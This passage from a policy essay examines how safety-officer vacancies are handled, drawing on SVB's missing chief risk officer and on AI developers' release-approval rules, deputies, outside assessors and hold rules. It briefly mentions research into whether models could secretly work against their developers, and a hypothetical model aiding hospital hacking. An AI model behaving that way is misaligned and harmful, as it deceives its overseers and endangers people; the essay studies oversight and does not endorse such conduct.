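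The vacancy began almost a year earlier. *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's review, reports that both the bank and its supervisors had concluded that the chief risk officer lacked the experience for such a large bank. In February 2022 the chief executive indicated that he would replace her. ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023) reported that the officer, Laura Izurieta, stepped down on 29 April and took a transition role, helping to look for her successor. She left the company in October.

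The sources disagree slightly about when the vacancy ended. The review says the search lasted until December 2022, and Insurance Journal's *SVB's Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus in Fed Probe* (2023) also says Kim Olson took over that month. Fortune (2023) dated her appointment to January 2023. Either way, the post was empty for at least seven months. Olson looked well qualified. SVB said she had thirty years' experience in finance, and it hired her from another bank, where she had been chief risk officer. But she had at most about three months in the post before SVB collapsed.

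The UK's 12-week rule would probably not have helped SVB, because the bank had planned its officer's departure since February. It would have needed an approved successor by the end of April, but it let the officer go before searching for one.

#### Who covered, and what the board's risk committee did

A committee of senior risk officers ran risk management during the search, so the bank avoided dual-hatting its finance chief or chief executive. But many of the officers were new, and in August 2022 supervisors noted that they were "still completing baseline assessments". A committee of newcomers may also find it harder than a single experienced officer to tell a chief executive that a profitable strategy is too dangerous.

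Banking Dive reported, citing the bank's proxy statement, that the board's risk committee had more than doubled its meetings to 18. Banking Dive took this as a sign of growing concern. The committee may also have been responding to supervisors, who in May 2022 had criticised the board's oversight, the risk-management programme and the internal audit department, and given the bank 90 days to reply.

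Since 2017, SVB had intermittently broken its own limits on how much a change in interest rates could reduce the bank's estimated long-term value. The risk committee received reports of these breaches, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board knew of them.

SVB's *Board Risk Committee Charter* (2022), dated a week before Izurieta stepped down, required the committee to take appropriate action when the bank exceeded a limit in its Risk Appetite Statement. That statement covered only a short-term measure of interest income, not the long-term measure, so the duty to act did not clearly apply to the most important warning. The committee could still have acted, because the charter also gave it general oversight of market risk. Regular reports to directors are a weak substitute for a risk officer if nobody has to explain why a number is alarming.

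#### Decisions made before and during the gap

Some of the bank's worst decisions came before the vacancy. In March 2022 it began to remove hedges, contracts that would have protected it against rising rates. In April it responded to a breach of its long-term limit by assuming customers would keep their deposits in the bank longer. This made the bonds look better matched to the deposits without removing any risk.

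SVB made other decisions while the post was empty. It removed the rest of those hedges in July. At the end of August, its own stress test showed it was roughly $18 billion short of the cash it might need over 30 days. In October, management changed the test's assumptions, which cut the modelled need by about $13 billion. The Federal Reserve could not establish the motive but criticised the bank for changing assumptions instead of improving its actual position.

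The October change is the best evidence that the vacancy did harm, because a chief risk officer should have challenged it. But the bank had made a similar change in April, around the time its officer was leaving, and its financial risk team had tended to work with the business instead of challenging it, so the vacancy probably weakened oversight that was already poor. An experienced officer starting in May might have kept the July hedges in place, though the bank would still have owned a large portfolio of bonds that were losing value.

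#### What the Federal Reserve blamed

The Federal Reserve's (2023) review does not treat the vacancy as a main cause of the failure. The cover letter blames senior leaders for failing to manage basic risks, directors for failing to hold them accountable, and the Federal Reserve's own supervisors for failing to act forcefully enough. The executive summary adds looser regulation as a cause and does not list the missing officer among its four main findings. The more detailed chapter says that a vacancy like this "removes one layer of important internal oversight", but that business and finance managers were responsible for managing the risks in the first place.

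The review also faults the outgoing officer, who, like the board and management, failed to see that a year-long programme to improve risk management was not working. Filling a post does little good if the holder cannot do the job, so it was reasonable to replace her, but it was a mistake to let her go before a successor was ready.

The Federal Reserve is more critical of how its supervisors handled the vacancy. They could have cited the bank for violating the rule that requires an experienced chief risk officer, but after consulting the Federal Reserve Board's staff, they decided not to because the bank was actively searching for one. The review later cites this as an example of supervisors crediting progress while overlooking how far the bank still was from the required standard. Without a deadline, a bank could answer any complaint about the empty post by pointing to its search.

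Supervisors had an option between ignoring the vacancy and trying to force a hasty appointment. The review suggests that, given the problems they found in May 2022, they could have sought temporary controls, such as limits on risk-taking, more reports to the board or an independent outside review. An AI developer without a safety officer could use the same controls until it finds one, for example by releasing a new model to only a few customers.

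The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) warns that its staff wrote with hindsight and had less than seven weeks for the inquiry. They were also investigating their own institution, although none of them had directly supervised SVB. Even with more time, the effect of one vacancy would be hard to isolate in a bank with so many other problems.

### Why these rules need someone outside the company

All five regimes address the competence of the person doing the job, and none automatically passes an empty safety post to the chief executive. The nuclear and medicines rules go furthest in requiring companies to arrange cover beforehand. The FCA also expects succession plans, while the airline and Basel rules leave more to the company's judgement once the post is empty.

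The time limits vary mainly with how quickly something can go wrong. A control room cannot go a week without a qualified operator, but an airline can probably manage for a few weeks without a director of safety. An AI safety officer's absence might be harmless for a month and then matter a great deal on the day of a release, so a single limit in weeks would suit the post badly. A developer could allow a longer search but require a qualified stand-in to be in place before any major decision.

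Outside authorities give these rules much of their force. The NRC decides who is qualified to operate a reactor, and the FAA decides whether an airline may do without a required post. A UK firm that wants to keep its stand-in beyond 12 weeks has to submit a replacement for the regulator's approval. Medicines regulators can inspect a company's back-up arrangements and, in serious cases, suspend its permission to sell a product. A company that breaks its own voluntary policy risks embarrassment, but it can usually keep operating.

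A supervisor with these powers may still choose not to use them, as at SVB, where the Federal Reserve knew about the vacancy and had a rule to enforce but waited. An AI developer could already copy part of the airline rule by promising to tell an outside reviewer within 10 days of its safety post falling vacant. The FAA's power over an airline's licence would be much harder to copy, because a developer in the United States does not need a licence to release a model.

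## Arguments for and against the chief executive as the fallback

Letting the powers of a vacant post revert to the chief executive has advantages, though the rules for banks, airlines, nuclear plants and drug companies do not use this approach for safety posts. Reversion matters most at AI developers whose safety officer can refuse a release, because the chief executive then gains a power that someone else used to hold.

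Researchers who study risk governance at AI developers have written a good deal about how to divide responsibility, but little about what happens when one of the responsible people leaves. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) comes close to addressing this when it considers letting outside evaluators take a serious concern to a body such as the board if the company's safety lead "does not, or cannot, respond adequately". That condition would include a lead who has resigned. But the proposal covers the evaluators' findings, and leaves open who inherits the lead's power to approve a release.

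### One accountable person and no gap in authority

Having the chief executive decide alone makes it clear who is responsible for approving a dangerous model, whereas two executives who approved it together could blame each other. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, advises AI companies not to split ultimate responsibility for managing risks between executives, because doing so can dilute it. He also quotes the complaint that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is", which is often made about layers of control.

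However, Schuett's advice is about the executives who run research and products. He wants a different person, the chief risk officer, to be accountable for the process that monitors and challenges their work. This supports having a chief executive and a separate safety officer, each with a clear job, more than giving both jobs to one person.

Reversion to the chief executive also ensures that somebody always has the authority to decide. Schuett describes several ways a company can fail to cover a risk: nobody is responsible for it, people are unsure who is, or the responsible person lacks the expertise, information or time to manage it. Reversion solves the first two problems but can easily cause the third, since a chief executive may not have a week to spend on a dispute about filters.

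Speed is a better argument for the chief executive as the fallback. If a released model starts helping criminals break into hospital computers at night, nobody should have to find an acting safety officer before switching it off. But a company can let the chief executive act alone to withdraw a model and still require someone else's approval to release one. Emergencies that call for a quick release are rarer. During a large cyberattack, for example, a developer might want to give defenders a model that finds weaknesses in software, even though attackers could use it too. Even then there is usually time to phone a deputy or a director.

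Supporters of reversion can also argue that the chief executive would control the decision anyway. At Anthropic, the chief executive would probably choose the acting officer and could pick someone who would sign anything. The acting officer's signature would then add paperwork and make the release look safer than it was. This objection is fair if the stand-in is weak. But the chief executive would still have to find someone willing to sign, and a candidate who refused could tell the board why.

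### When the chief executive inherits the check

The safety officer's approval is a check on the chief executive, so it stops working if the chief executive inherits it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* already applies this principle to the safety officer. If staff report a possible violation by the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient of the report must be a board member. Anthropic also recommends that developers whose models can automate AI research have controls to stop staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around internal rules on using them. It would be odd to restrict how a chief executive may use such a model but let them approve its release alone because the safety officer has resigned.

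*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues for the same kind of separation across the industry. It proposes several partly independent centres of control, including AI developers, large investors and the companies that use AI, each with its own source of influence and each watching the others. A safety officer who can refuse a release provides a similar check on a smaller scale, within one company.

Other checks would remain if the decision reverted to the chief executive. Anthropic promises to share each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, any of whom could raise concerns, and the board can overrule the chief executive. But the employees cannot withhold approval, and the directors may learn of the decision only afterwards. Outside scrutiny is also limited. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), few external assessments have examined whether developers follow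 their safety frameworks, partly because there are no standardised audits.

Commercial pressure is another reason to keep the chief executive's powers separate from the safety officer's. Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that pausing work on a model is extremely costly, so those involved have strong incentives to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. The chief executive probably feels this pressure most, because investors will ask the chief executive, not the safety officer, why a competitor launched first.

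A chief executive also has a lot to lose from a bad release. Schuett notes that Alphabet's share price fell 9%, wiping out $100 billion in market value, after Google's chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. But investors could see those mistakes at once, whereas a model that helps someone develop a weapon may do its harm a year later, mostly to people who own no shares in the company.

The officer may also have left over the same dispute that the chief executive would then settle. If an officer with a right of refusal resigned with a complaint like Jan Leike's about OpenAI's priorities, passing that right to the chief executive would let the chief executive approve what the officer had objected to. Many departures have other causes. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), for example, describes Johannes Heidecke's exit as part of a wider leadership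 shake-up. But a chief executive can also create a vacancy by ordering a reorganisation, and then gain the powers of the vacant post.

Supporters of reversion have a good reply to the argument about protest resignations. If a release must wait whenever the safety officer resigns, an officer who has lost a dispute over the release can block it for months by leaving. The officer would have more power after resigning than before, and would no longer have to give reasons. This objection to a hold rule is much weaker when a deputy is ready to take over, because the deputy can review the same evidence and approve the release if the officer was wrong.

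### A simple model of two approvers

A second approver adds less protection the more often the two people make the same mistakes. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the chief executive wrongly approves 30% of flawed risk assessments and the safety officer wrongly approves 20%. If both must approve and their errors are independent, 6% of flawed assessments get through (0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06), compared with 30% if the chief executive decides alone.

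In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. Both people read the same test results, hear from the same staff and know the same launch date, so an assessment that misleads one will often mislead the other. The share of flawed assessments that gets past both is:

c × s + r × √(c(1 − c) × s(1 − s))

Here c is the chief executive's error rate, s is the safety officer's, and r is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. If r is 0.5, the second part of the formula is 0.5 × √(0.21 × 0.16), or about 0.09, so about 15% of flawed assessments get through. That is half as many as under reversion, but two and a half times as many as with independent errors.

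An acting officer who defers to the chief executive is worse than one who only shares some of the chief executive's blind spots. If she keeps to her own standards, at most 20% of flawed assessments can get through, because she stops the other 80% herself. If she signs whatever the chief executive signs, her error rate rises to 30% and her errors match the chief executive's exactly. The formula then gives 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30, the same as under reversion, even though two people sign. If she defers in half of cases and judges the other half independently, 18% of flawed assessments get through.

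Joint approval also delays some safe models. Suppose that 10 of every 100 assessments are flawed, and that each approver wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. A chief executive deciding alone approves 3 flawed assessments and rejects 9 sound ones. Two independent approvers approve 0.6 flawed assessments on average, but reject about 17 sound ones. The company therefore accepts between three and four needless delays for each flawed approval it prevents. This seems worthwhile if the flaw could lead to a catastrophe and the delay lasts a few weeks, but not for minor updates.

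Real error rates could be very different, and there is little evidence for estimating them. In his 2022 article, Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether separating the people who take risks from the people who check those risks reduces risk, even though banks have done it for years.

### A deputy, a board committee or an outside reviewer

The same model can compare other people who might join the chief executive in approving a release. The assumptions are again invented.

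| Second approver | Assumption | Flawed assessments that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (reversion) | The chief executive decides alone | 30% |
| Deputy named in advance | Wrongly approves 25%; correlation of 0.5 with the chief executive | 17% |
| Board committee with its own information | Wrongly approves 50%; independent errors | 15% |
| Board committee briefed by the chief executive's staff | Wrongly approves 50%; correlation of 0.5 | 26% |
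| Outside reviewer with full access | Wrongly approves 20%; independent errors | 6% |
| Outside reviewer who sees half the evidence | Misses 20% of flaws in that half and all flaws in the other half | 18% |
| Nobody, under a hold rule | No releases until someone fills the post | 0% during the hold |

In this example, a deputy provides only slightly less protection than the officer and can start work the same day. The main danger is deference, which would raise the figure from 17% towards 30%. Naming the deputy early and leaving the permanent appointment to the board would reduce this danger. Schuett also mentions a slower problem that critics have found in other industries, where risk staff work so closely with colleagues who make money that they adopt those colleagues' attitude to risk. A deputy who has spent two years in the company's launch meetings could do the same.

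A board committee whose directors each miss half of all flaws does about as well as an expert officer who misses only a fifth, provided the directors' errors are independent. Most of the benefit of having several directors disappears if the chief executive's staff supply all their information. Schuett warns that part-time directors depend on executives who may tell them what they want to hear. He recommends an internal audit team that reports to the board and can tell directors how far to trust management's account.

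Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe how such a team could examine a model, the security around it, or the company's governance, including who may approve a release and who may override a safeguard. They expect governance audits to be cheap and to stay valid for a long time, because "governance structures and escalation authorities change infrequently". However, OpenAI's repeated changes of safety leadership suggest that these arrangements change more often than the paper assumes.

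An annual audit could miss most of a long vacancy. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so a nine-month vacancy would cover two or three releases. They also discuss unscheduled reviews, and a resignation would be a sensible reason for one. But an auditor should not become the stand-in, because they would later have to review approvals they had given themselves. Schuett writes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, so companies need outside reviewers as well.

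#### What outside reviewers may see and do

An outsider does not depend on the chief executive for promotion, but needs enough access to do the job. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would work inside the company as "embedded assessors". The program is an example of how much access an outsider might get, though OpenAI did not set it up to cover for a missing officer.

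In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz calls the four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, well chosen. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

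Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported criticism of these limits from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. Von Arx said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet, that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they could ask to talk to more employees.

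Even with full access, these assessors could not replace a safety officer, because they report findings but do not approve releases. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that the body receiving evaluators' concerns has to be sufficiently independent and able to compel action, and that the company needs to define which concerns are serious enough to send there.

Outside review can also take too long to fill a vacancy. Anthropic's outside reviewers receive a Risk Report within a week of when the board and the trust receive it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. The company prefers that they finish before the board and the trust consider the report, but does not require it. If a safety officer resigned ten days before a release, a reviewer who started that day and took the full 30 days would finish 20 days after the release. An outside reviewer can therefore stand in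 only if the company is willing to wait or the reviewer already knows the model.

#### Would anyone notice the vacancy?

A company can score well for its committees without having a plan for a missing member. In the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, one developer got 90% for its management risk committee, a governance board of four executives, but zero for naming an owner for each risk. The criteria for committees, risk owners and release decisions cover whether these arrangements exist, but not who takes over when somebody leaves.

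*Who Can Say No?* proposes that AI developers publish a map of their governance and a register of decisions. If the map named the person in each post and the register showed who had approved each release, a vacancy would be much easier to spot. Publishing these details would reveal little about the technology, so competitors would gain almost nothing.

### A hold rule that works in one direction

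A hold rule prevents flawed releases, but a badly written one also blocks decisions that would make people safer. Suppose a framework requires both the chief executive and the safety officer to approve "any change to a released model", and makes such changes wait while either post is vacant. If a user finds a way to get instructions for a biological weapon from the model during a vacancy, nobody can approve the stricter filter that would stop it.

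A one-way hold rule avoids this by applying only to decisions that loosen safeguards. The company compares each proposal with the protections in force when the post fell vacant. Anyone who normally has authority over the model can add protections, but a proposal that reduces them must wait for a properly appointed second approver.

| Decision during the vacancy | Effect on safeguards | What the rule does |
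|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a released model | Tightens | Allows it at once |
| Add a filter or restrict access | Tightens | Allows it at once |
| Pause a training run | Tightens | Allows it at once |
| Release a more capable model | Loosens | Makes it wait |
| Remove a safeguard because a competitor does without it | Loosens | Makes it wait |
| Replace one filter with another | Unclear | Makes it wait, unless the old filter stays on as well |

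OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions require difficult judgements, which a chief executive under pressure from that competitor should not make alone.

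Some decisions can reduce some risks and add others. A chief executive might argue that releasing a new model makes people safer because it refuses more dangerous requests than the old one. This could be true, but almost any release would qualify if the chief executive could decide what counts as safer. Unclear cases should therefore wait. If the old model is dangerous, the company can restrict it without releasing the new one.

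A strict one-way rule could also discourage caution. Suppose the chief executive tightens a filter in the first week of a vacancy, and the new filter turns out to block ordinary chemistry homework. Going back to the old filter would loosen the safeguards, so the company would have to keep the new one until it filled the post. A chief executive who expected this might not tighten the filter at all. The rule should let the company undo its emergency measures, but only back to the level both approvers had accepted, and only if nothing learned since shows that level was unsafe.

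AI developers already use parts of this idea. Williams and Freund write that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The July 2026 version expressly allows Anthropic to hold off on training or releasing models even when its commitments about competitors don't require it to. Neither provision is about vacancies, but under both, stopping is easier to justify than going ahead.

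In November 2026, OpenAI described a similar requirement, with a safety review before a model advances from research to use by staff and another before public release. However, it wrote only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. If someone else can carry out the required review, a model could still advance while the group has no members. To make this a rule that holds models back during a vacancy, OpenAI would have to name the reviewers whose approval is required.

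The main objection to any hold is that competitors keep working. Anthropic gave this reason for no longer promising to match its safeguards to the danger regardless of what others do. It argued that if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. This argument has some force against a six-month hold, but much less against one that the company can end the same day by bringing in a deputy it has already named.

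A company without a suitable deputy could limit the hold on a release to, say, 30 days. After that, a board committee advised by an outside expert would take over the missing officer's half of the approval. The committee should be free to refuse or ask for more tests, because if the release went ahead automatically on day 31, the chief executive could avoid the second approval by leaving the post empty.
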